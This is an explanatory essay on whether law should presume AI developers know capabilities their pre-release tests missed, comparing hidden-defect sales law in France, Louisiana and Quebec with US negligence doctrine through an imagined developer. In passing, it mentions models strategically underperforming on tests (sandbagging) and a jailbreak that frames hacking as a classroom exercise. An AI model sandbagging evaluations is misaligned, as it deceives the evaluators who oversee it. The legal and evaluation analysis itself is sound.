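# Should AI developers be presumed to know capabilities they never elicited?

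## What developers test for and what the law means by knowledge

A presumption of knowledge is a legal rule under which a court treats the maker of a product as having known of a defect, without proof that the maker knew. The sales law of France, Louisiana and Quebec already applies such a rule to manufacturers. Whether it should also cover developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models matters in practice because people often find out what a model can do only after its release. Developers test for dangerous skills beforehand, but users and outside researchers, who are more numerous and sometimes have better methods, later find skills that the developer missed.

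An imaginary developer called Marlow tests whether its new language model can break into computer systems. Its staff set the model fifty practice break-ins, allow one attempt at each with a plain written instruction, and record four successes. Marlow publishes the score, describes the risk as low and releases the model. Five weeks later, outside researchers give the unaltered model a command line, a memory for notes and twenty attempts per task, and it succeeds at thirty-one. A criminal then uses the researchers' method to lock a hospital out of its records. If the hospital sues, should the court treat Marlow as having known what its model could do?

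### Capability and elicitation

Capability here means something a model can do under some feasible way of using it, even if no one has yet made it do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, defining capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". By that definition Marlow measured correctly, since the model could do 8% of the tasks under Marlow's conditions. The dispute arises only under the wider meaning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar philosophical account, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it).

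Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, or give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They generate many answers and keep the best one. They have several copies of the model criticise each other's work, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Further training can also draw out ability. According to AISI, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a developer measured before release and the best that others later obtain from the same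 model. For Marlow, the gap is 27 tasks out of 50.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model has a capability if some feasible way of using it works, so a single success is enough to show it. Showing that the model lacks the capability would require every feasible way to fail, and no tester can try them all. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what its model can do, which an outsider with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model's strengths may exceed. Models can also strategically underperform on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

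A failed test is still some evidence of inability, and it is stronger evidence after months of varied, well-funded effort than after one plain prompt. Riegler and colleagues, however, accept elicitation as an upper bound on risk only under strong assumptions. Readers therefore need to know the method as well as the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes this complaint about AI research in general, and treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one testing configuration. Marlow could truthfully have written that its model solved four of fifty tasks with a plain instruction and a single attempt, but the test did not support the further inference of "low risk".

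### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from using a capability for harm, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose Marlow had found all thirty-one successes before release and trained the model to refuse such requests, but an outsider then got around the refusals by presenting each break-in as a classroom exercise. Marlow would have known about the capability but not about the weakness in the safeguard, and a court might reasonably judge that differently from ignorance of the capability itself.

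Refusal and inability can look alike in a test. If staff test a highly skilled model that has already learned to refuse, and they count each refusal as a failure, they will record a low score. Anyone who later gets past the refusals will seem to have found a new capability, because the original test measured the safeguard rather than the model's skill.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

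Actual knowledge is what the maker in fact knew. FindLaw's legal dictionary entry *Knowledge* describes it as direct and clear awareness. A kettle company with a folder of complaints about melting handles has actual knowledge that the handles melt. The same entry gives a second sense, awareness of information that would lead a reasonable person to inquire further, which makes the boundary of actual knowledge less clear than the kettle example suggests. Marlow did not know about the thirty-one successes, but it probably knew that outsiders often beat a developer's scores.

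Constructive knowledge is what a court treats a maker as knowing because a reasonable maker would have found it out. A company that sells ladders without ever loading one to its rated weight may sincerely believe the rungs will hold. If an ordinary load test would have bent them, the company has constructive knowledge of the weakness. The U.S. Code's section on civil penalties for consumer safety violations defines "knowingly" to cover both actual knowledge and what a reasonable person would know in the same circumstances, including what due care would have revealed.

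Wilful blindness lies between them, much nearer to actual knowledge. The leading American statement of the doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, choosing a model sold overseas that carried no US patent markings. It copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the attorney missed SEB's patent. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not.

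Justice Kennedy dissented because, in his view, wilful blindness is not knowledge and judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He argued that a person can think a fact highly probable and still honestly conclude that it is false. The case concerned patents, so it does not decide how courts should treat unsafe products. Still, its standard shows what would count as wilful blindness in an AI developer. Marlow, as described, would not count as wilfully blind, because it ran a test and believed the result. The answer would change if Marlow's engineers had expected a good scaffold to produce a high score and its managers had cancelled the run for that reason.

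### Presumptions

Under each of these standards, the injured party still has something to prove. A rebuttable presumption reverses that burden, so the maker must prove otherwise. An irrebuttable presumption removes the burden and does not allow the maker to prove otherwise.

Used-car sales provide an example of a rebuttable presumption of knowledge. *Redhibition, Implied Warranties, and Waivers in Louisiana* (Nedzel, 2024) describes a 1998 appeal over a car that turned out to have substantial flood damage. The court held that a dealer who would be expected to have inspected a car must show that it made a reasonable inspection and found nothing. The salesperson's affidavit denying any knowledge of the damage was not enough, though a dealer with a proper inspection record could have won.

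Nedzel also describes a case that illustrates the irrebuttable kind. The body of a camper trailer came loose from its frame after nine days and 135 miles with its owners, and the court presumed that the manufacturer had known of the defect. If the law allows no rebuttal, the manufacturer can't overcome that presumption with a perfect record of factory inspections, or even with proof that no inspection could have found the fault. In that last respect, an irrebuttable presumption differs from constructive knowledge. Marlow lacked actual knowledge of the higher score, and whether it had constructive knowledge depends on what a reasonable developer would have tried. Under an irrebuttable presumption, the law would treat Marlow as having known, assuming that the capability counts as a defect at all.

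### What turns on knowledge

Courts can hold a maker liable without finding that it knew anything, so a presumption of knowledge often affects how much the maker pays more than whether it pays. Nedzel explains that in Louisiana, a seller who did not know of a defect must first get a chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the seller owes the buyer the price, interest and certain expenses. A seller who knew also owes damages and attorneys' fees, as does a manufacturer. Public penalties can depend on knowledge too. Under the U.S. Code, a person who "knowingly" breaks the consumer product safety rules faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series, before adjustment for inflation.

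Knowledge also affects whether a contract can limit liability. A Louisiana buyer may waive the warranty against hidden defects, but the waiver fails if the seller declared that the product had a quality the seller knew it lacked. Nedzel cites a case in which Yamaha had advertised a boat motor as having "unmatched reliability and durability", and the court refused to enforce an otherwise valid waiver. A published safety score could be treated like that advertisement. If the law presumed that Marlow knew about the thirty-one successes, its statement that the risk was low would count as a knowingly false declaration, and the liability limits in its terms of service might be unenforceable. Those terms would matter to Marlow's customers, but the hospital never agreed to them and would have to rely on other law.

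Of a maker's duties, the duty to warn depends most directly on knowledge, because nobody can warn of a danger they are unaware of. In one federal appeal reproduced by the legal database vLex, a plaintiff asked for a jury instruction that the law presumes a vendor to have been fully informed of all risks at the time of sale. The trial judge refused and gave an instruction that limited the duty to certain dangers, beginning with those the manufacturer actually knew about. The appeal court affirmed. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998) later set out a middle position for breach of warranty claims. A maker is not liable for failing to warn of risks that were unforeseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed, but it must have the knowledge of an expert in the field and keep warning about risks that emerge after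 the sale.

Heyer-Schulte, the maker of the silicone breast implants in that case, could hardly plead ignorance. It received 129 complaints of ruptures in 1976. The gel it used failed a ninety-day toxicity test, and nothing in the record showed that the company ever repeated the test. Its president rejected a proposed warning that escaped gel might have "untoward consequences". As in this case, proof of actual knowledge usually comes from letters, complaints and test reports in the maker's own files, so a company that runs fewer tests has fewer such documents for a court to read.

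Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, generally require something worse than carelessness. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer’s Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which had called testing a "complete waste of time". The court ruled that a jury could find that the company knew of an unreasonable danger and of ways to reduce it, and that doing nothing amounted to wilful disregard for safety. The refusal to test counted against Ingersoll-Rand because there was evidence that it already knew of the danger. A presumption would treat a developer as having known of a danger without such evidence, and courts probably should not punish anyone on that basis.

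### The argument for a presumption

The case for extending the rule to AI developers has four premises.

1. The law presumes that makers know of defects because makers control the product and can test it.
2. An unelicited capability can be a defect that was present at release.
3. The developer could have found it.
4. The rule would lead developers to test better.

The first premise rests on the old idea that, as Nedzel puts it, the one who created a thing is in the best position to know of any defects in it. The flooded-car decision added that only the seller has proof of an inspection and its results. Both reasons seem to carry over to Marlow, which trained the model, holds the test logs and decided how much to spend on testing. But control of the product may be weaker evidence of knowledge here than it is with vehicles, because the model's skill appeared only after somebody else had built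 a scaffold, whereas the trailer's fault appeared in ordinary driving.

Marlow's case supports the second premise in one respect, because the model was the same on release day as it was five weeks later. But a capability is not a defect just because it was present at release. In sales law, a defect typically makes a product useless, or so inconvenient that the buyer would not have bought it. Skill at finding security holes may be what some customers are paying for, and the person it injures often had no part in the sale.

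The third premise depends heavily on the word "could". The outside researchers used a command line, memory and repeated attempts, all well-known techniques, so Marlow could have done the same before release. If they had used a method invented a year after release, the premise would be false, and a presumption would treat Marlow as knowing something that nobody could have discovered at the time. Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's own assessment is always incomplete, because others will bring different methods to the model. If they are right, the premise will hold for some capabilities and fail for others, however diligent the developer is.

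*Operational Agency* (2026) tries to get round this difficulty by treating training a model on a body of text as a form of research. It proposes to charge the developer with constructive knowledge of the risks that the text reflects. It leaves the exact limits of that knowledge to the courts, which would need to draw them narrowly. A model's training text may describe almost every known kind of computer attack. That puts Marlow on notice that its model might learn to carry out attacks, which is a good reason to test, but Marlow can't know from the text alone whether the model did learn, or how well.

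The fourth premise is a prediction about behaviour, and its truth doesn't depend on the other three. Where liability depends on actual knowledge, a developer that tests thoroughly and finds something alarming has created evidence against itself that it could have avoided by barely testing. A presumption of knowledge removes that advantage, but its effect on testing depends heavily on whether it can be rebutted. If it can, a developer benefits from having a record of serious testing. If it can't, the court will treat Marlow as knowing however many tests it ran, so its remaining reason to test is that testing might prevent the harm and the resulting lawsuit.

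## Sales laws that presume a manufacturer knew of hidden defects

Roman law gave buyers a remedy for hidden defects only if the seller actually knew of them. In *ABB Inc. v. Domtar Inc.* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada traced the presumption of knowledge to jurists in pre-revolutionary France, especially Robert Joseph Pothier. According to Pothier, an artisan who sells his own work must pay for any damage a defect causes while the buyer is using the work for its intended purpose, including damage to the buyer's other property, even if the artisan didn't know of the defect. A merchant who sells other people's work has the same duty, because he should know his wares and sell only good ones.

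Pothier accepted that the artisan might be completely ignorant of the defect, and treated that ignorance as the fault. In his view, anyone who practises a craft in public vouches for his skill in it (*spondet peritiam artis*), so he should have all the knowledge the craft requires. The rule began as a guarantee of competence, although lawyers now express it as a presumption about what the seller knew. The older version may suit artificial intelligence better, because a developer that sincerely doesn't know what its model can do isn't deceiving anyone but may be selling something it doesn't understand well enough.

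### How French courts made the presumption irrebuttable

The French Civil Code of 1804 made what a seller owes depend on what the seller knew, and it left out Pothier's rule for artisans. Under article 1646, translated in French Business Law's *Article 1646 of the French Civil Code*, a seller who was unaware of the defects owes only the price and the costs of the sale. Under article 1645, a seller who knew of them also owes the buyer all damages. French courts still apply the 1804 wording of article 1645, which is reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023). Suppose a farmer pays €40,000 for a tractor, and a hidden fault starts a fire that destroys a barn worth €150,000. The seller owes the farmer about €40,000 if they did not know of the fault, and about €190,000 if they did.

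Neither article mentions manufacturers or presumptions. The courts added the presumption by interpreting article 1645 much as Pothier would have. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre commerciale — 5 juillet 2023* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, describes the case law as old and constant, and cites decisions going back to 1972. Courts always presume that a professional seller knew of the defect, and the seller may not rebut the presumption. In the example, a tractor dealer would owe the full €190,000 even if it could prove that it didn't know of the defect.

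The 2023 case also concerned a tractor. In 2015 a company, AGB, ordered one from Soetaert, to be fitted with a wood chipper. The tractor had been on the road since 2013, and its engine had a hidden defect. The appeal court in Caen cancelled the sale and ordered Soetaert to refund the price and pay for the hire of a replacement. Soetaert and its insurer objected that the rule stopped a seller from proving in its defence that it had not known of the defect. They argued that this disproportionately restricted the right to present evidence, which is part of the right to a fair trial under article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They added that the restriction was especially hard to justify when the buyer was also a business.

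The Cour de cassation rejected both arguments. It reasoned that professional sellers have the skill to judge the qualities and faults of what they sell, and that the presumption forces them to check their goods meticulously before the sale. The court held that the rule is necessary to protect buyers who lack that skill and does not disproportionately restrict the seller's rights.

This reasoning is persuasive for a used tractor, because a mechanic can take the engine apart and a dealer that skips the inspection saves money at the buyer's expense. It is less persuasive for a fault that no inspection could have found, a situation the court did not discuss. The presumption makes the seller pay for such a fault but can't make the seller find it. Many of a model's unelicited capabilities may be more like an undiscoverable fault than a worn engine.

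French courts have also had to decide who counts as a professional seller. In the Cour de cassation's *Chambre commerciale — 17 janvier 2024* (2024), a forestry company had supplied a contractor with a machine that caught fire during refuelling. The contract was a hire-purchase agreement. The appeal court applied the presumption of knowledge because the company worked professionally in forestry. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the decision because the lower court had not asked whether the company habitually sold such machines, so expertise in using a machine is not enough to trigger the presumption.

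People who sell something they made themselves may be presumed to know of its hidden defects even if they lack expertise. The Connexion's *French court warns DIY home renovators can face hidden defect claims* describes two home sellers who denied knowing of any faults after an expert found that unskilled people had done the building work. The judges rejected their defence and treated them as effectively equivalent to professionals. An AI developer would qualify on both grounds, as it makes its models and sells them for a living.

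French law makes one exception, for buyers in the same trade as the seller. The Supreme Court of Canada, which surveyed French law for comparison, explains that a professional seller may rely on a clause limiting its liability only if the buyer has the same speciality and could have detected the defect. French courts have seldom applied the exception and interpret it strictly. A developer that sold a model to a rival developer might benefit from it if the rival's own tests could have revealed the same capability, but a developer that sold the model to a bank would not.

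### Louisiana's two rules about the same ignorance

Many of Louisiana's rules on defective goods date back to Napoleon's draft code, as Nedzel notes, but the state's code did not expressly presume that manufacturers knew of defects until 1993. Louisiana courts had by then applied that presumption for years. In the leading case, from 1972, a public relations firm bought a new Mercedes-Benz that stalled in traffic and had other defects. The dealer went out of business, so the firm sued the American distributor, which had inspected the car and prepared it for sale. The Louisiana Supreme Court held that the owner's manual, which limited the warranty to repairs and replacement parts, did not limit the warranty provided by law, and that the distributor stood in the position of a manufacturer. It reasoned that a supplier who puts cars on the market represents to the public that they are suitable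 for use. A company that sold another developer's model under its own brand might face a similar argument.

Under the present rule, given in FindLaw's *Art. 2545. Liability of seller who knows of the defect*, a seller that manufactured the product is "deemed to know" of any redhibitory defect, meaning one serious enough to let the buyer undo the sale. The article has no exception for a manufacturer that can prove its ignorance. A manufacturer therefore owes damages and attorneys' fees even if it didn't know of the defect, while a dealer owes them only if it knew.

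The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 2531. Liability of seller who knew not of the defect* sets out the dealer's more lenient treatment. It also lets a dealer that has had to compensate a buyer recover its whole loss from the manufacturer, if the defect existed when the manufacturer delivered the product. No contract term can limit that claim. The loss therefore tends to fall on the manufacturer, whichever company the buyer sues first.

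The seller's knowledge also affects the time limit for suing. Nedzel explains that a claim against a seller who did not know of the defect expires four years after delivery, or one year after the buyer discovers the defect if that comes sooner. If the claim is against a seller who knew of the defect, or a manufacturer, the buyer has a year from discovery, however late that is. If a buyer discovered a defect in a model five years after delivery, a claim against an innocent reseller would already have expired, but the buyer would still have a year to sue the developer.

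Louisiana has nearly the opposite rule for injuries. The Louisiana Products Liability Act of 1988 contains the only theories on which a claimant may recover from a manufacturer for damage caused by its product, according to LegalFix's *§2800.52. Scope of this Chapter* (2018). LegalFix adds that the Act does not cover damage to the product itself or economic loss from its failure where redhibition already allows recovery. A buyer who wants a refund therefore uses the sales rules, while someone injured by the product generally uses the Act.

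According to Justia's *§9:2800.59. Manufacturer knowledge, design feasibility and burden of proof* (2023), a manufacturer can defend its design under the Act by proving that, when the product left its control, it did not know of the dangerous characteristic and could not have known of it given the scientific and technological knowledge reasonably available at the time. It can instead prove that it could not have known of the claimant's proposed safer design, or that this design was not feasible. Lack of knowledge is also a defence to a claim that the product needed a warning.

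Marlow is the imaginary developer whose model managed four out of fifty break-ins before release and thirty-one afterwards. If that skill counted as a defect, and the outside researchers had used a technique invented a year after release, the two rules would lead to different results. Marlow would count as having known of the defect if a customer sued for a refund and damages. If an injured person sued under the Act, Marlow could prove that the defect had been impossible to discover and win. But the researchers actually used well-known techniques, so Marlow would probably lose both cases.

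Louisiana gives a disappointed buyer a stronger presumption than an injured person, and the size of the claims may explain why. The sales rule mostly decides who bears the loss from a bad purchase, which has some relation to the price. Injury claims can far exceed what the maker earned from the product, which may be a reason to let it argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen the danger. A claim over an AI model that helped with a serious cyberattack belongs with these larger claims.

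### ABB v. Domtar

Quebec's version lies between these two. Its leading case concerns a manufacturer that introduced a new part without testing it and waited to hear from its customers. In 1984 the paper company Domtar was building a mill at Windsor, Quebec. It agreed to pay Combustion Engineering Canada (C.E.), Canada's largest producer of recovery boilers, $13.5 million for one of these machines, which process a liquid by-product of papermaking. The top of the boiler held a superheater with 75 miles of steam tubes, joined by about 48,000 rigid welds.

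In the 1970s C.E. noticed that its rigid "A-style" weld caused cracks, and in 1977 it switched to a new rigid weld, the "H-style". Believing it had solved the problem, C.E. waited for buyers' comments instead of doing a stress analysis of the new weld. From January 1983, internal memos circulated about problems with the H-style weld and about unhappy customers in Canada and the United States. By then C.E. was also using a flexible attachment, the hinge pin. Domtar's project manager asked about hinge pins at a meeting in October 1984. C.E. replied that they were available for another $500,000, less than 4% of the price, but did not mention the cracking. Domtar didn't pursue the matter.

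The boiler started operating in September 1987. Eighteen months later the superheater began making an unusual noise, and Domtar shut it down. Tests found 6 leaks and 764 cracks, although Domtar inspected only a fifth of the welds in detail. C.E. replaced 789 welds with hinge pins, and the boiler was out of service for 13 days. The companies could not agree on a permanent repair, so in October 1989 Domtar had one of C.E.'s competitors replace the whole superheater. An examination of the old one then found 3 more leaks and 859 more cracks. The replacement, which had hinge pins, ran for ten years without a reported leak.

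The trial judge decided that the cracks were a design feature rather than a defect, because the boiler could still operate. He nevertheless made C.E. pay for failing to inform Domtar of what it knew about the two kinds of attachment. The Quebec Court of Appeal held that there was a latent defect after all, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed. It required four things of a latent defect:

- the defect was hidden, in the sense that a prudent buyer with the same expertise would not have found it;
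- it was serious enough that the buyer would not have bought the thing at that price;
- it existed at the time of the sale;
- the buyer did not in fact know of it.

C.E. argued that hinge pins were just a better product, and that Domtar was too sophisticated a buyer to plead ignorance. The Court accepted that selling an improved version does not make the earlier version defective, a point that would protect AI developers, who replace their models every few months. But each version must be fit for its purpose for as long as a buyer could reasonably expect, and an engineer who testified for C.E. conceded that such tubes should normally last 15 to 20 years before cracking. Domtar's representative had sat on an industry committee and knew that opinions on the attachments differed, but neither Domtar nor its consultants knew that the rigid welds were the probable cause of the cracks. The Court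 held that expertise in running boilers does not make a buyer an expert in designing them.

The contract limited C.E.'s liability, but C.E. could rely on that limit only if it rebutted the presumption that it had known of the defect. Quebec law applies this presumption most strictly to manufacturers. The Court called manufacturers the "ultimate experts" on their goods because they control the labour and materials used to make them. Some scholars, following Pothier and French law, thought that a manufacturer could never rebut the presumption.

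The Court disagreed. Quebec's legislature had written "presumed" rather than "deemed" in article 1729 of its current Civil Code, and that code lets a party rebut this kind of presumption with contrary proof. Under article 1728, a seller owes full damages if it was aware of the defect or "could not have been unaware" of it. Article 1733 uses the same words to stop a seller from limiting its liability unless it has disclosed the defect. In the Court's view, the legislature would not have needed these words if professional sellers could never dispute that they were aware of a defect. The sale fell under the older Civil Code of Lower Canada, but the Court found that the result would be the same under either code.

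To rebut the presumption, a manufacturer must prove that it did not know of the defect and could not have discovered it even by taking every precaution that a buyer could expect of a reasonable seller in the same circumstances. The Court quoted a 1938 decision that compares the seller with "the most competent and diligent person in his position".

The Court had so far recognised only two defences. A manufacturer may prove that the buyer, a third person or an overwhelming outside event caused the problem. It may also argue that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers still debate whether this second defence, known as development risk, applies between parties to a contract. Commentators whom the Court cited knew of no manufacturer that had ever rebutted the presumption.

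C.E. raised neither defence and relied on its good faith. The Court held that an honest belief in one's product is not enough. C.E.'s competitors, and even its own parent company, had already changed their standard attachments, so the necessary knowledge plainly existed. C.E. lost its liability limit and had to pay for the replacement superheater Domtar had installed eighteen years earlier.

C.E.'s conduct in 1977 was much like Marlow's. Both companies relied on a hopeful assumption that a known kind of test could have corrected, and left customers to discover the truth. The Court also wrote that it is not enough for a manufacturer to release a product and then "wait for reactions from users", but it was referring to a manufacturer that already knows of a serious problem. C.E. had years of memos by the time the boiler went into service, and the Court found that it had known of the trouble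 with rigid welds since the early 1980s. The case is therefore better authority on concealment than on ignorance. For AI, the closest parallel is a developer that receives reports of a dangerous skill in one model and then sells a successor with the same skill without telling its customers.

If the skill is a defect, the test for rebuttal still gives a workable answer in Marlow's case. Marlow did not know how skilled its model was, but its ignorance would not be justified, because the outside researchers used ordinary tools that a customer could expect a reasonable developer to try. If the successful method had not existed at release, Marlow could plead development risk, though a Quebec court might not accept that plea from a seller.

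A more recent Quebec case suggests that such a plea might fail. The law firm Robinson Sheppard Shapiro's *The Excavator Lost Its Mind, But The Court Of Appeal Did Not!* (2025) describes a claim over equipment destroyed by fire. If a purchase wears out or breaks down too early, Article 1729 presumes that it had a defect, that the defect existed at the sale, and that it caused the breakdown. The trial judge found that the cause of the fire remained unknown and dismissed the claim. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, because the seller had to prove misuse or an overwhelming outside event and had proved neither. On the firm's account those are the only defences, which would exclude development risk.

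### Do the reasons hold for a trained model?

Courts and scholars have justified the presumption by the maker's expertise, its control over production, the honesty it owes to buyers, and the difficulty of proving what it knew. These reasons normally all apply at once, as they did to C.E., which designed and made the boiler, kept quiet about it and held the memos. Some of them can apply without the others when the product is a trained model whose developer never specified what it should be able to do.

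Expertise can mean that the maker knows more than the buyer, or that it knows enough to have found the fault. An AI developer almost always knows more about its model than an ordinary customer does, though not always more than the outside researchers who test it. It is much more doubtful that the developer knows enough to have found the fault. An engineer can calculate the stress on a steam tube from its dimensions, its material and the temperature of the steam, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate from the training data and the amount of computation how well a model will break into a hospital's network. The developer has to test the model, and the result depends on how it runs the test.

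Pothier would reply that people who lack the knowledge to practise a craft shouldn't practise it in public. Taken literally, this would bar anyone from selling an advanced model, because no one fully knows what such a model can do. It makes more sense as a rule about who pays. The developer chose to sell something it only partly understood and earns the revenue, so it should bear the losses. This is a serious argument for strict liability, under which a maker pays regardless of fault. But the argument doesn't depend on what the developer knew, so it gives no reason to presume that the developer knew what the model could do.

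A developer's control over its model is also weaker evidence of knowledge than a manufacturer's control over a boiler. C.E. chose the H-style weld and decided where each one went. A developer chooses the training data and method, then finds out what abilities resulted. Louisiana's definition of a construction defect illustrates the difference. As reproduced in Justia's *§2800.55. Unreasonably dangerous in construction or composition* (2006), it covers a product that deviates materially from the maker's own specifications or from otherwise identical products. Marlow had no specification for how well its model should break into computers, and every copy of the model is the same. A claimant would therefore have to challenge the model's design or the lack of a warning, and on both points the Act lets a manufacturer plead that it could not have known.

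A developer does control the release of its model. Until then, it can test the model for as long as it likes, and usually nobody else can test it without permission. This is a good reason to require thorough testing and to blame a developer for missing what such testing would have found, but not a good reason to treat the developer as having known the results of tests that nobody had yet thought of.

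The argument from honesty depends on the seller having something to hide. Nedzel describes Louisiana's warranty as an application of the general duty of good faith, meant mainly to protect buyers from dishonest sellers. In Quebec, presumed knowledge amounts to presumed bad faith. This reasoning fits a developer whose staff saw an alarming result and left it out of the published report, but not Marlow, which reported the only result it had. Marlow's failing was to call the risk low after a weak test, and a court could address that by asking whether the statement was careless or misleading.

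The best reason for applying the presumption to AI is that knowledge is hard to prove. The Supreme Court of Canada has said that in the country's common-law provinces, the buyer has to prove that the seller knew of the latent defect or recklessly disregarded what it should have known. Domtar could have met that burden only because C.E.'s employees had written memos and kept them. A customer of an AI developer faces the same obstacle, and perhaps a worse one, because the developer holds the test logs, internal messages and records of cancelled experiments, and an outsider may not know which experiments to ask about. A presumption would make the developer produce these records.

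This reason supports only a rebuttable presumption, however. If the purpose is to bring the evidence into court, a developer fulfils it by producing a full record of serious testing. An irrebuttable presumption would make that record irrelevant to whether the developer knew. The Quebec test is therefore a better model for AI than the French rule, though perhaps with a more generous defence when a capability was elicited by methods that did not exist at release.

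### Buyers and third parties

All these presumptions apply between a seller and a buyer. They fit even AI customers imperfectly, since many pay for access to a model on the developer's computers, which a court would not readily treat as the sale of a thing. Many of the worst harms people fear from AI, such as cyberattacks, would fall on strangers who have no contract with the developer.

Sales law can indirectly make a seller pay for harm to people who bought nothing from it. When the forestry machine in the 2024 French case caught fire, it also damaged neighbouring properties. The contractor's insurer sued the machine's supplier, and the appeal court awarded the insurer the machine's price plus about €95,000 for compensating other people, evidently the neighbours. The Cour de cassation set aside the €95,000 because the supplier might not be a professional seller. If the supplier had habitually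 sold such machines, the presumption that it knew of the defect would have made it liable for all the damage the defect caused. Similarly, a company that used a developer's model, harmed a third party and paid compensation might try to recover the money from the developer.

The hospital in Marlow's case could not use this route, because its only connection to Marlow is through a criminal's use of the product. It would have to rely on rules that protect people whether or not they bought anything. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *§2800.54. Manufacturer responsibility and burden of proof*, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a reasonably anticipated use of its product by the claimant "or another person or entity". The hospital would therefore need to persuade a court that Marlow should have anticipated criminal use. Lextenso (2023) explains that in France a producer can face claims under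 both the hidden-defect warranty and product liability law, depending on the kind of harm. Outside the law of sale, Louisiana, Quebec and much of Europe give makers some form of defence for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time. The hospital would face this defence, which Marlow's own customers in France or Louisiana could avoid by suing under sales law.

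## Rules that ask what the maker should or could have known

The hospital's claim against Marlow would fall under the general law on careless conduct and defective products. Under most of these rules, courts ask what a maker should have known, or what anyone could have known, when it released the product. For a time, some American courts judged products in hindsight instead, which is closer to the presumption in sales law, but most of them later stopped. In Europe, a maker can often avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, although new rules for software will make that harder.

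### An expert's knowledge and a duty to test

The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeal decision under Texas law, is the classic American statement of what a manufacturer should know. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when the lung disease asbestosis disabled him. He then developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before the trial. He had known the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers thought it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers, none of which had ever warned insulation workers of the danger or tested how its products affected the people who used them.

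The manufacturers could hardly argue that the danger was unknowable. A doctor had described asbestosis in an asbestos weaver in 1924, and by the mid-1930s the hazard was generally accepted. In 1945, researchers who examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or longer to appear, so the study was bound to miss most cases. When I. J. Selikoff and colleagues published a study of 1,522 insulation workers in 1965, they reported signs of asbestosis in almost half. Marlow's test, with one attempt per task and no tools, had a weakness similar to the shipyard study's.

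The jury found four of the six remaining companies negligent, but also found that Borel had been careless of his own safety. His widow won on strict liability instead, against all six, and the appeal court affirmed. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must at least keep up with scientific discoveries, and is presumed to know what can be learned from them. It must also test its product, with an amount of research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not simply rely on others to warn of dangers.

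American law therefore already has a limited presumption that makers know the published science. For an AI developer, that would include any elicitation technique that researchers have described publicly. Marlow couldn't defend itself by saying that its staff had never read about scaffolds. But it can't learn from the literature how well its own model breaks into computers, and the court relied on the duty to test to cover facts of that kind. The court also held that a seller must warn only of dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. A developer that tested in proportion to the danger and found nothing would normally have met its duty.

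The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, adopted much the same position in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under the Restatement, as quoted in the *Vassallo* opinion on Justia, a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". If a maker skips a reasonable test, the court treats the maker as knowing the result, so the maker gains little by not testing. It is difficult to decide which tests are reasonable.

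Borel's case was about warnings, which are poorly suited to preventing AI misuse. Borel testified that he would have left the trade if he had known how dangerous the dust was. A warning that Marlow's model was good at breaking into computers would probably not have reached the hospital, and it might have attracted the criminal. The hospital would do better to argue that Marlow should have added safeguards, restricted access or delayed the release.

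### What reasonable care would require of a developer

Arguments of that kind belong to the law of negligence, under which a person who fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as the main basis of liability for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can do many kinds of work. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Negligence also covers harm from a model the developer never sold, such as a stolen model or one used only internally.

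Ramakrishnan's main objection to stricter liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns to steal from a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Under negligence, a court can weigh the value of the lessons against the risk.

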